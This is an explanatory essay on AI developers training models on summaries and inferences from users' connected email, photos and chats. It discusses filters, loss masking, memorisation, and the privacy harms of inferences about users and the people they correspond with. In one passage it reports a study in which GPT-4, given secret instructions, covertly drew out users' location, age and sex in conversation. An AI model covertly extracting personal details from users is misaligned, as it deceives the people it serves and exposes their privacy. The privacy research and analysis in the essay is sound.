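# Training AI models on inferences about users instead of their raw data

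## How summaries and inferences about users become training data

AI assistants such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT run on large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text. Developers keep training these models after release, partly on data from their users. Users can now connect an assistant to their email, photos, calendar and files, so records of their conversations can contain many details of their private lives.

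Some developers respond to this worry by distinguishing raw data from derived data. Raw data is what the user or other people wrote, sent or recorded, such as emails, files, photos and chats. Derived data is anything a model produces from raw data, such as an excerpt from an email, a summary of it, or an inference about the user, which is a conclusion that the raw data supports but may not state. These developers say they don't train directly on a connected inbox or photo library, but do train on chats and some of the derived data that appears in them. How much this protects people is debatable. A summary may omit or keep details that could hurt someone, and an inference may reveal something that no single email contained.

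The clearest case on record is Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini draw on a person's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search history. Google launched it in the United States in January 2026. The current terms are in Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps*, a help page. There the company states that Gemini does not train generative AI models "directly" on the Gmail inbox, on Drive, Calendar and the other Workspace apps, or on the imagery and audio in a Photos library. It does train them on "summaries, excerpts, generated media, and inferences" from the user's relevant emails, files, media and transactions, which Gemini uses to answer prompts. (Generated media would include a picture that the model makes from the user's own photos.)

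Google acknowledges that when an email or file is brief or particularly relevant to the prompt, "the summary may just be the email or file". Its promise not to train on the whole inbox therefore doesn't cover individual messages. A short message that answers a question can go into training word for word, subject to whatever filtering comes later.

In the launch announcement, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), the Google vice-president in charge of the Gemini app, wrote that the company trains on "limited info", such as prompts and the model's responses. He did not mention summaries or inferences, but Venkatachary (2026) did in *Building Personal Intelligence*, a white paper from the same month. The range of sources has since grown. In June 2026, Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* listed no financial app. By November, the list included Google Wallet,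 with payment methods and details of bank accounts that users link through services such as Plaid.

### One request, step by step

Venkatachary gives the example of a user who asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip. Gemini first searches the user's account. It finds the hotel booking and the flight's arrival time in recent emails, then earlier restaurant reservations that indicate the user's taste. It can also use saved places, photos, past chats, Search queries and YouTube history. The search uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so a search for the trip can find a booking confirmation that doesn't contain the word "trip".

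The results have to fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Gemini 3, the model behind the launch, had a window of one million tokens (words or pieces of words), and a person's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude. Google's solution is "context packing", in which the system picks out relevant pieces and condenses them. This is presumably where most of the summaries and excerpts come from. Because the condensing is meant to make the material fit, it will tend to keep any personal detail that helps with the answer.

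Inferences enter at the same stage. For example, three old bookings at vegetarian restaurants suggest that the user is vegetarian, even if no email mentions it. Some inferences are wrong. In Venkatachary's example, a user buys heavy metal tickets as a present for a brother, and the model concludes that the user is a fan. Woodward describes a father who has hundreds of photos from a golf course but doesn't like golf and was only there for his son.

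Gemini then writes its answer, and the conversation goes into the user's saved activity, where much more than the visible exchange can be stored with it. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says the company collects data including chat summaries, "personalised insights" and "model thinking steps", the working text that a model writes while producing an answer. Google trains on prompts, responses and information about how its models generated those responses. For the restaurant request, the thinking steps would very likely restate the hotel, the dates and the supposed tastes. The same detail can therefore appear in the summary, the thinking steps and the answer, and a filter has to catch it each time.

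A setting named Keep Activity controls whether these records go into training. With the setting on, Google saves chats for 18 months by default and may train on them. With it off, Google holds new chats for 72 hours and does not train on them unless the user sends feedback. Clicking "thumbs down" can send Google the last 24 hours of chats, including any content from connected apps. Temporary chats also stay out of training, but Woodward describes them as a way to use Gemini without personalisation. Gmail and the other Workspace apps cannot connect to Gemini while Keep Activity is off, so a user who wants personalised answers from the inbox has to leave on the setting that permits training. Disconnecting Gmail later does not delete the activity Google has already saved. Sood (2026) reported in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* that, since October 2026,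 Google's privacy policy has also allowed some information from Personal Intelligence to be used to personalise advertising.

Woodward says Google takes steps to "filter or obfuscate" personal data before training. Google makes a similar commitment on its help page for the Search version of the feature, with an exception for cases of abuse or harm. The June terms for Gemini said Google would reduce personal information *or* apply techniques like differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one record or one person can change an algorithm's output. The "or" matters because filtering provides no such limit, and a user cannot tell from the wording which treatment a given conversation received.

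Google also sends some conversations to human reviewers, including staff of outside contractors, after disconnecting the chats from users' accounts. Reviewers judge whether responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. According to its Search page, reviewers may see summaries, excerpts and inferences from emails and files, and Google again warns that a summary may be the whole email. Reviewers do not see the pictures themselves in a Photos library except in cases of abuse or when the user has submitted feedback. Google keeps reviewed Gemini chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals.

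Some emails are more sensitive than a restaurant booking. For example, an imaginary user named Dana might have a one-line email that reads "Dana Whitlock, oncology follow-up with Dr Reyes, Thursday 9:40." Dana asks Gemini when to leave home on Thursday. The search finds the email, which is too short to condense, so the summary repeats it in full. The answer gives the time and quite possibly the reason for the trip. The thinking steps may also note that the user seems to be a cancer patient.

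According to Woodward, Google tries to keep Gemini from making "proactive assumptions" about health, though Gemini will discuss the subject if the user asks. This limits what Gemini brings up in conversation, but the training terms contain no matching exception for health. Google warns on the same help page that the data may touch on race, religion and health. It advises users not to connect an app that holds personal or confidential information they would not want used in training; almost every email account probably holds such information.

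### From raw text to synthetic records

"Derived data" ranges from a copied sentence to a statistic about millions of people. Dana's email could produce each of the forms below.

| Form | What it is | What Dana's email might become |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The original text | "Dana Whitlock, oncology follow-up with Dr Reyes, Thursday 9:40." |
| Excerpt | Words copied from the original | "oncology follow-up … Thursday 9:40" |
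| Summary | A shorter restatement | Dana has a hospital appointment on Thursday morning. |
| Inference | A conclusion that the original supports but need not state | Dana has, or has had, cancer. |
| Aggregate | A count or average over many people | Two per cent of this week's requests concerned medical appointments. |
| Synthetic data | Artificial records that a model generates to resemble real ones | A reminder to an invented patient about an invented appointment |

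Under its terms, Google uses excerpts, summaries and inferences for training. A different rule applies to anonymised data. The Keep Activity setting does not control whether Google processes chats to create it, so Google can do this even when the setting is off.

Each row of the table is further from the original wording than the last, but not necessarily less sensitive. The inference states that Dana has cancer, which her email never mentions. An aggregate protects her if it covers a million people, but hardly at all if it covers three. For a message this short, the top rows can be identical, since Google's terms allow the summary to be the email itself.

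### What training does with the text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. To train it on a passage of $T$ tokens, a developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to lower the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the tokens that actually came next. Developers first train the model to reduce this loss on a huge, general collection of text, which is called pre-training, and then refine it in what OpenAI and others call post-training. Conversations with users are a natural source of data for post-training. One method is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as answers that a reviewer has improved. Another is reinforcement learning, in which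 the model produces answers, a person or another program scores them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.

A model can lower its loss on Dana's email in two ways. It can learn a general pattern, for instance that appointment reminders tend to end with a time, or its weights can store specifics such as the name, the clinic and 9:40. Storing details specific to particular training examples is called memorisation. Google treats it as a real risk, and in a white paper on privacy technology recommends reducing it by combining filtering with differential privacy or k-anonymisation (which makes each record look the same as at least *k* − 1 others).

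Memorisation matters because outsiders can exploit it once the model is finished. In extraction, someone gets the model to output memorised training data, perhaps by typing the first words of an email and letting the model continue. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. A simple test computes $L$ for that record and compares it with $L$ for similar records that the model never saw; an unusually low value is evidence that the model was trained on the record. Membership inference can do harm even if the model never outputs any of the record. If the training set consists of conversations about cancer treatment, knowing that Dana's chat is in it is enough to link Dana to cancer treatment.

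This process helps explain Woodward's defence of the practice. While in line at a tyre shop, he asked Gemini for his minivan's licence plate number, and Gemini found it in one of his photos. He writes that Google does not train its systems to learn the number, but to understand that "when you ask for one, we can locate it".

That is possible, depending on how Google builds the training examples. Suppose an example contains the retrieved number as background, followed by an answer that repeats it. If the loss covers only the answer, the model can lower it by copying the number from the background. It then learns to look things up, as Woodward says. If the loss covers the background too, or if the developer discards the background and keeps the answer, the model has no earlier copy of the number to use, so it learns to predict the number by storing it. Google says that it trains "off of" summaries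 and excerpts, which fits any of these arrangements. If the filter has already removed the number, the model can't learn it from the example. Otherwise, Woodward's assurance depends on a design choice that Google has not described in its public account of the feature.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI trains ChatGPT further on users' conversations to improve it unless they opt out, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Users with personal accounts can opt out by turning off "Improve the model for everyone". OpenAI doesn't train on data from Business, Enterprise and Edu workspaces by default, and it says some connected sources have extra restrictions.

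OpenAI's rule for Google apps that a user connects to ChatGPT resembles Google's own rule, and both use the word "directly". Even when the training switch is on, OpenAI does not train its "generalized models" on data "accessed directly" from those apps. When the switch is off, OpenAI does not train on app data even if it appears in a conversation. The wording implies that a ChatGPT user can connect Gmail and still refuse training, which Gemini's settings do not permit.

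Of OpenAI's policies, the one on health is closest to Google's terms. Users can link health accounts to ChatGPT, and OpenAI says it does not train its foundation models on the data those accounts sync. Depending on the user's settings, however, it may use conversations that refer to the data, "and content derived from it", to improve its models. So OpenAI would not train these models on a synced blood test result, but it could use ChatGPT's explanation of what the result means for the patient.

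Stored memories are another form of derived data. ChatGPT can keep notes on a user from one conversation to the next, and some of these notes reach the people who help to train it. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and to rate and criticise the replies, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic. The contractors do not see usernames, but *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) noted that they can see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. This summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. A reviewer who opens a single question about a rash may therefore also see a short profile of the person who asked it, so the derived data adds to what the raw prompt reveals.

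Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. Constantin adds that this applies to users who have turned on the relevant setting, and that the company says it removes account identifiers first.

### What the filters catch

Google and OpenAI both rely on software to strip personal information from text before people read it or models are trained on it. Neither Google's terms for Personal Intelligence nor its white paper on the feature gives an error rate for this step. Google also says that a summary is the whole email "in some cases" and that "a subset" of conversations goes to reviewers, but it doesn't give figures for either.

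OpenAI has disclosed more, because it publicly released a version of its filter. The model, Privacy Filter, labels each token of a text and masks those in eight categories: names of private individuals, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web links, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. OpenAI reports that, on a public benchmark, the filter found 98.04% of the personal details (its recall) and that 94.04% of what it masked was correctly masked (its precision).

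Those are good scores, but the chance of missing something grows with the number of sensitive details. If each detail has a 1.96% chance of being missed, independently of the others, then a conversation with twenty of them has a chance of $1 - 0.9804^{20}$, or about one in three, of keeping at least one. Real conversations may also be harder than the benchmark. On one specialised kind of text, the filter's combined score for precision and recall rose from 54% to 96% after OpenAI fine-tuned it on examples from that field. OpenAI warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers, does worse when context is limited, "especially in short sequences", and is not an anonymisation tool. The company also acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can get past its safeguards and reach reviewers.

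Google's admission about brief emails concerns short sequences. If the released filter worked perfectly on Dana's email, it would mask her name, the doctor's name and the date, but it would leave the words "oncology follow-up" because none of its eight categories covers medical conditions. That may be enough to protect Dana if nothing else in the conversation points to her, but it is much less likely to be enough if a summary of her memories appears above the conversation. OpenAI's own pipeline may do better because it runs a fine-tuned version of the filter, but the company's announcement doesn't give that version's categories or error rate.

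## The case for training on derived data

Filters miss some details, so they can't justify training on derived data on their own. Developers have a better argument, that a model can learn a skill from someone's data without learning the facts in it. Woodward's licence plate is the simplest example. In the same exchange, Gemini searched Gmail to work out which trim of minivan he owned. From requests like this, a model can learn that photos of a car often show its plate and that emails often record what someone bought. Those lessons help every user, and the model can learn them without memorising Woodward's plate number, which is useful only to him, if it can look the number up each time he asks.

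### Separating the skill from the fact

A record of such a request has several parts, and most of them don't contain the number.

| Part of the record | What a model can learn from it | Contains the number? | How a developer can treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | What people ask for | No | Keep as background |
| The model's plan | Which source to try first | No | Train on it |
| The search | Which words find the right photo | No | Train on it |
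| The search result | The number itself | Yes | Keep as background, or replace the number |
| The answer | How to report the result | Yes | Train on it, or replace the number first |

The usual tool for treating the parts differently is a loss mask, which changes the loss from the previous section to

$$L_{\text{masked}} = -\frac{\sum_{t} m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{\sum_{t} m_t},$$

where $m_t$ is 1 for tokens that the model should learn to produce and 0 for the rest. A masked token stays visible as background, so the model can copy from it but gains nothing by predicting it.

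The answer still contains the number, but training may do little to make the model memorize it, because the model can copy it from the search result. Suppose each character of the plate is a letter or digit and a single token. A model that has to guess gives the correct character a probability $p$ of about 1/36, while a model that can copy might give it 0.999. Training raises the correct token's score by an amount proportional to $1-p$, which is 0.97 for the guess and 0.001 for the copy. Training's push to learn the number is therefore almost a thousand times weaker when the model can copy it.

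A developer who wants a wider margin of safety can replace the real number with the same invented one in both the search result and the answer. The model can still learn to copy the number from the search result, and any number it memorises is false. A filter that removes the real number from the search result but misses it in the answer could cause more memorisation than no filter, because the model has nothing to copy and can lower its loss only by learning the number.

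### How well masking works

Researchers who train models to use search engines already mask retrieved text, for reasons unrelated to privacy. *Search-R1* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with and without the mask on a model with seven billion parameters, and the masked version consistently did better. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) explains that without a mask, the model learns to generate the retrieved content instead of learning when and how to search. This considerably strengthens the developers' case, because even a company that cares only about performance has a reason to mask. However, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, calls the rule simple to state but easy to get wrong, and recommends automatic checks that stop the training run if the mask is faulty.

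The best experimental support comes from Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. They used a model to add database lookups to Wikipedia text. A sentence about Napoleon's birthplace, for example, included a query for the place and the value the database returned. They then trained small models from scratch on this text, with the returned values masked. The largest, with 382 million parameters, correctly completed 58.1% of a set of short factual statements with the database and 38.5% without it. An ordinary model trained on the same articles completed 52.0%.

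So the model had learned to look things up. Some of those statements are easy to guess, though, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge stays in the weights. Their test on 200 invented authors is cleaner, since no model could have read about them before. The loss on facts about these authors fell quickly under ordinary fine-tuning but stayed high throughout when those facts were masked.

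A result from medicine looks worse for the developers. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on documents where names appeared only in the input, not in the text the models had to produce. One was a three-billion-parameter model trained on German hospital discharge summaries. When they prompted it with the words that came just before a name, it produced a name from the dataset 4,803 times, up from 945 before fine-tuning. It gave the correct name for the passage only six times, the same as before. Leakage rose on some datasets and fell on others. Szep and colleagues don't specify whether the loss covered the input as well as the output. If it covered both, they measured what happens without a mask, but if it covered only the output, masking protects people less than the calculation above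 implies.

The masking rule also has a gap. It masks what the model retrieved but trains on what the model wrote, including summaries and inferences. *R-Search* (2025) masks retrieved documents and trains on the evidence the model extracts from them, because this makes the model better at selecting and combining facts. Applied to a mailbox, the same method would mask Dana's email about her oncology appointment and train on the model's sentence restating it.

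A developer can correctly reply that the restatement is only a copy as long as the email remains in the training example as context. Keeping the raw email there, masked, may therefore protect Dana better than deleting it and keeping the summary, even though deletion sounds more private and better fits a promise not to train "directly" on the inbox.

The licence plate is also an unusually easy case because it is an arbitrary string, which a model can only look up or store. By contrast, the model concludes that Dana has cancer by applying a general rule about what oncology appointments mean, so it doesn't need to store anything about Dana. In this case, training strengthens the model's tendency to draw the conclusion.

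### Data minimisation, need and choice

Developers can also argue that training on derived data uses less data. The privacy-law principle of data minimisation requires an organisation to use no more personal data than its purpose needs. Google's policy paper *Generative AI and Privacy* (2024) interprets this as using data that is "adequate, relevant, and limited to what is necessary", which need not be a small amount. Derived data fits that description much better than a whole inbox. If a user has 50,000 emails and a question about a hotel needs two of them, the other 49,998 stay out of training.

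The reduction in personal data shrinks as someone makes more requests. Someone who makes five personal requests a week, each drawing on ten emails, could put summaries of up to 2,600 emails into training in a year, and these would tend to be the emails that mattered most. Some irrelevant emails would also get in because searches return them by mistake. A developer could train only on requests that the model handled badly, and drop any retrieved item that the correct answer doesn't use. Both steps would strengthen the minimisation argument, but Google's terms don't promise either.

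Shorter text should also be easier to filter. At the miss rate OpenAI reports for its public filter, the chance of missing at least one sensitive detail is about 6% for a summary with three, compared with about 33% for a conversation with twenty. A short text also gives the filter less context, so a sensible fix would be to run the filter on the full original text and then remove the same details from the summary. Filters also remove things they should keep. Google found that one identifier it was considering filtering had the same format as the four coordinates that describe a box, so removing it could have made the model worse at geometry.

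I find no such easy fix for the next problem.

An assistant can't get much better at working with personal context unless its developer has examples of such work. Venkatachary's list of known errors shows how much this work depends on details of the user's life. Gemini may suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left. It may recommend the sequel to a book the user returned a day after buying it, or propose a steakhouse a week after the user said they don't usually eat steak. Public text contains few mailboxes in which a refund follows a purchase. Google argued in 2024 that personal agents would have to keep learning from personal data to be effective.

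The same paper warned that masking personal data could hinder a model's understanding of language, which counts against the claim that skills and facts separate cleanly. Google's main example was historical and current events, where a model needs the names. For private details, masking may do only modest harm. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) masked repeated appearances of personal details in emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. This cut the rate at which the details could leak by about 80%, while perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts new text, rose by 5.73%.

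Finally, users choose to take part. Woodward stresses that connections are off by default and that users decide which apps to link. But the people who wrote to those users didn't choose to take part, and Google says the feature draws insights about "your relationships, and people in your world". A user's choice can also come to cover more over time. Gemini gets access to any data that later appears in a connected app, and the October change on advertising that Sood reported came months after the first users had connected their accounts. In the EU and UK, Google mostly relies on its "legitimate interests" to improve its models, and asks for consent only for certain features.

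A developer can answer that email providers have always processed messages from people who never signed up, and that these people lose nothing if the model learns no facts about them. The second answer is better, but it means the argument from choice depends on whether the model can learn skills from the data without learning facts about people.

### What developers could do instead

A developer who needs examples could invent people, with mailboxes, calendars and photos, and train the model on those instead of on real users' data. OpenAI (2025) says in an overview of its privacy practices that it increasingly uses its own models to generate synthetic training data. But the quality of synthetic data can be poor. Szep and colleagues discarded about 30% of a public set of synthetic financial documents as low quality, and what remained still had repetitive entries such as "John Doe". Real mailboxes,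 by contrast, are full of shared accounts, half-finished plans and presents for other people.

Still, once Google can describe an error, it can write a fictional mailbox that triggers it. Reproducing the errors about the returned book and the brother's concert tickets would take a few emails each. Real users are most valuable for revealing errors that nobody has thought of, and finding those requires far fewer users than routine training on everyone's conversations.

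Paid volunteers could provide much of the raw data, and a developer can tell them exactly what they are giving up. Google already uses "trusted testers" for some features that produce images, according to Venkatachary, and OpenAI trains on feedback from employees and hired trainers as well as from users. But volunteers are few and probably differ from the general population. Their mailboxes also contain other people's messages, so relying on volunteers reduces the number of correspondents affected but doesn't solve the problem of getting those correspondents' consent.

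Another option is federated learning, which Google's 2024 paper names as a promising technology. Each phone trains a copy of the model on its owner's data and sends back only the changes to the weights, which a server averages across many phones. Neither the emails nor the summaries leave the device. The changes can still reveal something about the data, so developers often combine this approach with differential privacy. The largest models are too big to train on a phone. The benefit is also smaller for Gmail, because Google already holds the emails on its servers.

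A developer could also choose not to train on this data. Google promises Workspace customers that it won't use their content to train generative models outside their organisation without permission. In its *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub*, Google makes a narrower promise that personal data in the Photos app doesn't train generative models outside Google Photos. These products show that an assistant can use private data without a general model being trained on it. They don't show that the assistant would be as good if no one's data had ever been used in training, and Google didn't offer Personal Intelligence to business accounts at launch.

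The strongest alternative to the current practice seems to be using invented mailboxes to address known errors and a modest number of paid volunteers to find new ones. To justify also using ordinary users' data, a developer would need to show how much better the assistant is with that data than without it. Google's launch announcement and white paper do not include this comparison.

### The premises

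The developers' case needs four things to be true:

- **Turning raw data into derived data removes identifying detail.** Summaries and filters have to take out what could hurt someone, including in short messages.
- **Models learn the skill and not the fact.** This can make up for failures of the first premise, because a detail that slips past the filter does little harm if the model never stores it. It does nothing about human reviewers, who read the text itself.
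- **Users can consent and withdraw.** Google wrote in 2024 that removing the influence of particular examples from a trained model was an unsolved research problem. Withdrawal is therefore only complete if the model stored nothing about the user in the first place.
- **The skill itself is harmless.** Better masking doesn't help here. If training works exactly as Woodward describes, the model gets better at finding personal facts and drawing conclusions from them, whoever is asking and whomever the facts concern.

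## The case that an inference can expose more than its source

Several privacy scholars dispute the developers' view that the original email is the danger and that each step away from it makes the data safer. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argue that collecting data is less of a problem than what an organisation can infer from it and the decisions it then makes. On this view, a conclusion about a person can do harm that none of the underlying records could do alone.

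### From receipts to a pregnancy

The standard example is the American retailer Target, which built an algorithm to identify pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented products, vitamins and cotton balls. *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* (Solove, 2025) retells the story of a man who complained that Target was sending his teenage daughter advertisements for baby products, and then found out that she was pregnant. Few people would think to hide a purchase of cotton balls, but many small pieces of data can together reveal far more than each one seems to, which Solove calls the "aggregation effect".

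A little arithmetic shows how it works. Suppose that 3% of an assistant's users are pregnant, and that a mailbox contains three clues: a pharmacy receipt for vitamins, a cancelled wine subscription, and a run of blocked-out mornings in the calendar. Suppose also that these clues are three, four and five times as common among pregnant users as among the rest, and that they are independent of each other. The odds that this user is pregnant are then

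$$\frac{0.03}{0.97}\times 3\times 4\times 5\approx 1.86,$$

which is a probability of 65%. The strongest clue alone would give only 13%. If the model writes "the user is probably pregnant", that sentence is much more sensitive than the receipt, the cancellation or the calendar.

It also has a 35% chance of being wrong. The Target story is an anecdote about one family and leaves out how many customers got the advertisements by mistake.

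### What language models can infer

Target had to build an algorithm to make its inferences. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested whether off-the-shelf language models could infer personal details from ordinary text. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles, choosing forums where people were likely to reveal personal information. They spent about 112 hours reading the comments and labelling eight attributes by hand where they could: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. The researchers could see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine for harder cases, while the models saw only the comments.

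GPT-4, the best of the nine models, matched the human label 85.5% of the time with its first guess and 95.2% of the time within three guesses. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%). Sex is easy to guess because there are few possible answers. GPT-4's 86.2% accuracy on location is more impressive because the model had to name the place itself. In one example, a commenter complains about getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

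The labels were careful guesses that the Reddit users never confirmed, and the test covered only attributes for which a human reader had already found evidence. So the 85.5% figure measures how closely GPT-4 agreed with an attentive person. It probably overstates how well GPT-4 would do on someone who posts little about themselves, and the test would miss anything a model can spot but a person can't.

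The models' low cost and speed may matter more than their accuracy. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models made their inferences for a hundredth of the money and in 1/240th of the time that people would need. A stalker could always have read through one person's entire posting history, but hardly anyone could have done that for a million people. The models of 2023 also refused few requests. Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's 10.7%, and some of Google's refusals were probably reactions to other sensitive topics in the comments.

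In a second experiment, GPT-4 played a friendly chatbot with secret instructions to find out where the user lived, their age and their sex. It guessed correctly 59.2% of the time over 224 conversations. GPT-4 also played the users, with instructions not to reveal those details. The result therefore shows that the method can work, but not how well it would work on people.

These figures are out of date because developers have replaced every model in the study. Accuracy rose with model size, from 51% for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 to 66% for the largest, so current models can probably do at least as well as GPT-4 did. An assistant like Gemini also has much better evidence. Reddit users post under pseudonyms and often try not to identify themselves, whereas a mailbox holds receipts, bookings and letters from the doctor.

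### Years of records in one line

An inference is also short. Someone with access to Dana's account might need an hour to work out from her emails that she has cancer, but "Dana has cancer" fits in a database field or in the summary of memories that a reviewer sees above a chat.

The US Supreme Court recognised the difference in 1989, in a case that Solove discusses. Journalists had asked for the FBI's dossiers on individuals and argued that the contents couldn't be private because they came from public records. The Court disagreed, seeing a "vast difference" between records scattered across courthouses and police stations and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". The people in the dossiers had a privacy interest in the compilation, even though anyone with enough patience could have found the separate facts.

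Condensing also removes context. Dana's email is dated, so a reader three years later can see that it concerns an old appointment. The line "Dana has cancer" leaves out the date and the fact that it rests on a single email. Wachter and Mittelstadt worry that such records can outlast their original purpose, follow a person from one system to another, and make it hard to start again.

Developers can reasonably reply that an explicit statement is easier to filter out than scattered clues. A filter for diagnoses would remove "Dana has cancer" but might miss a pregnancy implied by a receipt, a cancellation and some blocked-out mornings. A company could therefore make derived data safer than raw data by deleting every inference about health before training, though Google doesn't promise this in its terms.

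### When the inference is wrong

The mistakes that Google describes, about golf and heavy metal, lead to little worse than a bad recommendation. A mistaken inference about illness, debt or pregnancy could do more harm if an insurer, an employer or a relative believed it. A profile is also more likely to contain an error the more inferences it holds. If it contains eight, each with GPT-4's 85.5% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is $1-0.855^8$, or about 71%.

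Some wrong inferences are easier to correct than others. Wachter and Mittelstadt give the example "Jessie is a homeowner", which Jessie can disprove with a document. Their other example, "Jade will default on a loan in the next five years", is much harder to challenge. The bank statements behind it may all be accurate, so Jade has no false record to point to, and nobody can test the prediction until the five years are up.

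*Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) argues that many celebrated AI inferences are badly grounded. To detect political views, for example, developers typically gather likes, friend counts and whatever else is available from people who state their party, train a model on the patterns, and apply it to people who haven't stated one. The model measures how much someone resembles a group of Democrats or Republicans, but its developers report that it has discovered the person's politics. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call this "conceptual overfitting", which means fitting a trait to data that have little to do with it. They are similarly sceptical of claims to read sexual orientation from faces, or depression from the colours in Instagram photos.

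This criticism is a useful corrective to the idea that AI can infer anything from anything, but it isn't very comforting, because a baseless guess about someone's sexuality can still ruin their life if the wrong person believes it. It also applies less to mailboxes, because an oncology appointment is evidence of illness in a way that a face is not evidence of sexual orientation.

### People who never signed up

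Many of the people who appear in a user's email or photos have never used the assistant. Google says it uses Photos data to infer the user's relationships to the people in the pictures, depending on the user's settings. The connected data can also include contacts' phone numbers, addresses and birthdays.

Suppose Dana's sister Ruth emails her to say that she isn't drinking wine until the autumn, and asks her not to tell their parents. Dana later asks Gemini to choose a restaurant for dinner with Ruth. Gemini finds the email, infers that Ruth is probably pregnant, and suggests somewhere with good alcohol-free drinks. Dana's saved activity, which Google can use for training, now contains a record of Ruth's probable pregnancy.

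The theory of contextual integrity explains precisely what has gone wrong. The information scientist Helen Nissenbaum set it out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), and even a critical article, *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, calls it perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science. According to Nissenbaum, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, not that it stays secret. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness has not agreed that an employer may know. The theory describes each flow by five features, and four of them change between Ruth's email and the training data.

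| Feature | Ruth's email | Training on the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it is about | Ruth | Ruth |
| Sender | Ruth | Gemini, answering Dana |
| Recipient | Dana | Google, and possibly its reviewers |
| Kind of information | Not drinking until the autumn | Probable pregnancy |
| Conditions | In confidence, between sisters | Google's terms, which Dana accepted |

Dana may reasonably decide to share her own medical appointments with Google, but she can't make that decision for Ruth, who doesn't know there is a decision to make.

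Google could answer that its filters and its removal of account details protect Ruth. If no one can tell who the user is, "The user's sister is pregnant" doesn't identify anyone. That is a good answer if the filtering works and nothing else in the conversation points to Dana. Another fair objection is that assistants of this kind are too new to have settled norms, which makes contextual integrity harder to apply. But Wachter and Mittelstadt point out that a use of data can become normal without becoming justified, so they would not want Google to settle the matter simply by making the practice common.

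Filtering names does not protect another group of outsiders, the people who merely resemble a user. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that the point of collecting data in a digital economy is to relate people to one another as members of populations, and that this produces much of both the social value and the social harm. Target could flag one customer as pregnant because it had learned from others what pregnant customers buy. Similarly, what a model learns from Ruth's email could help it recognise a pregnancy in a stranger's mailbox, without either of them having a say.

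### Rules for the inference itself

If ordinary data can reveal sensitive facts, a rule that protects only certain kinds of data will leave many of those facts exposed. In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) calls the special legal categories for health, religion and similar data a "dead end" for this reason. He wants legal protection to depend on the harm and risk that a use of data creates. Engelmann and Nissenbaum think the kind of data should still count, along with who shares it, who receives it and why. On either view, Google's distinction between an inbox and the inferences drawn from it is not enough to show that a use is safe, because, like the legal categories, it only sorts data by kind.

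Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a "right to reasonable inferences", partly because European law gives people weaker control over inferences than over data they supplied themselves. The right would cover high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, and those that are hard to verify but used in important decisions. Before drawing such inferences at scale, an organisation would have to explain why the source data are an acceptable basis, why the inference is relevant to the purpose, and whether the data and methods are reliable. The person could then contest the inference, although the organisation would not have to change it. German law used to impose similar duties on credit scoring, including a ban on predictions that relied only on someone's address.

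Dana's question about when to leave home illustrates the relevance test. Gemini could reasonably use her email to work out a departure time. Her diagnosis has no bearing on that, so Gemini would not need to note in its thinking steps that she seems to be a cancer patient, even if she is. Ruth's pregnancy is a harder case because it is relevant to choosing a restaurant.

The proposal fits credit scores better than chatbots. A lender draws the same few inferences about every applicant and can justify them in advance, whereas a language model may draw a new one in any conversation. Google would probably have to write rules for whole categories, as it already tries to limit what Gemini assumes about health. Wachter and Mittelstadt also reject the simplest remedy, letting people stop companies from building models, because they think it would disregard substantial public and commercial interests.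 So their argument supports limits on which inferences a company draws, but it doesn't by itself rule out training on the permitted ones.

### What training adds

GPT-4 could profile Reddit users without any training for the task. Staab and colleagues also found that the models had memorised only a few common web links and quotations from the comments. Likewise, Gemini makes inferences about Dana while answering her, and would continue to do so if Google stopped training on them. So perhaps these scholars are objecting to personal assistants, whether or not companies train on the inferences.

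Training doesn't create the inference, but it can make a temporary conclusion last. Gemini needs the information about Ruth's pregnancy only until it has picked a restaurant. If the conversation then goes into a training set, there is another copy outside the chat history that Dana can see and delete. Reviewers may read that copy, and a model that millions of people use may memorise it, though good masking makes this less likely.

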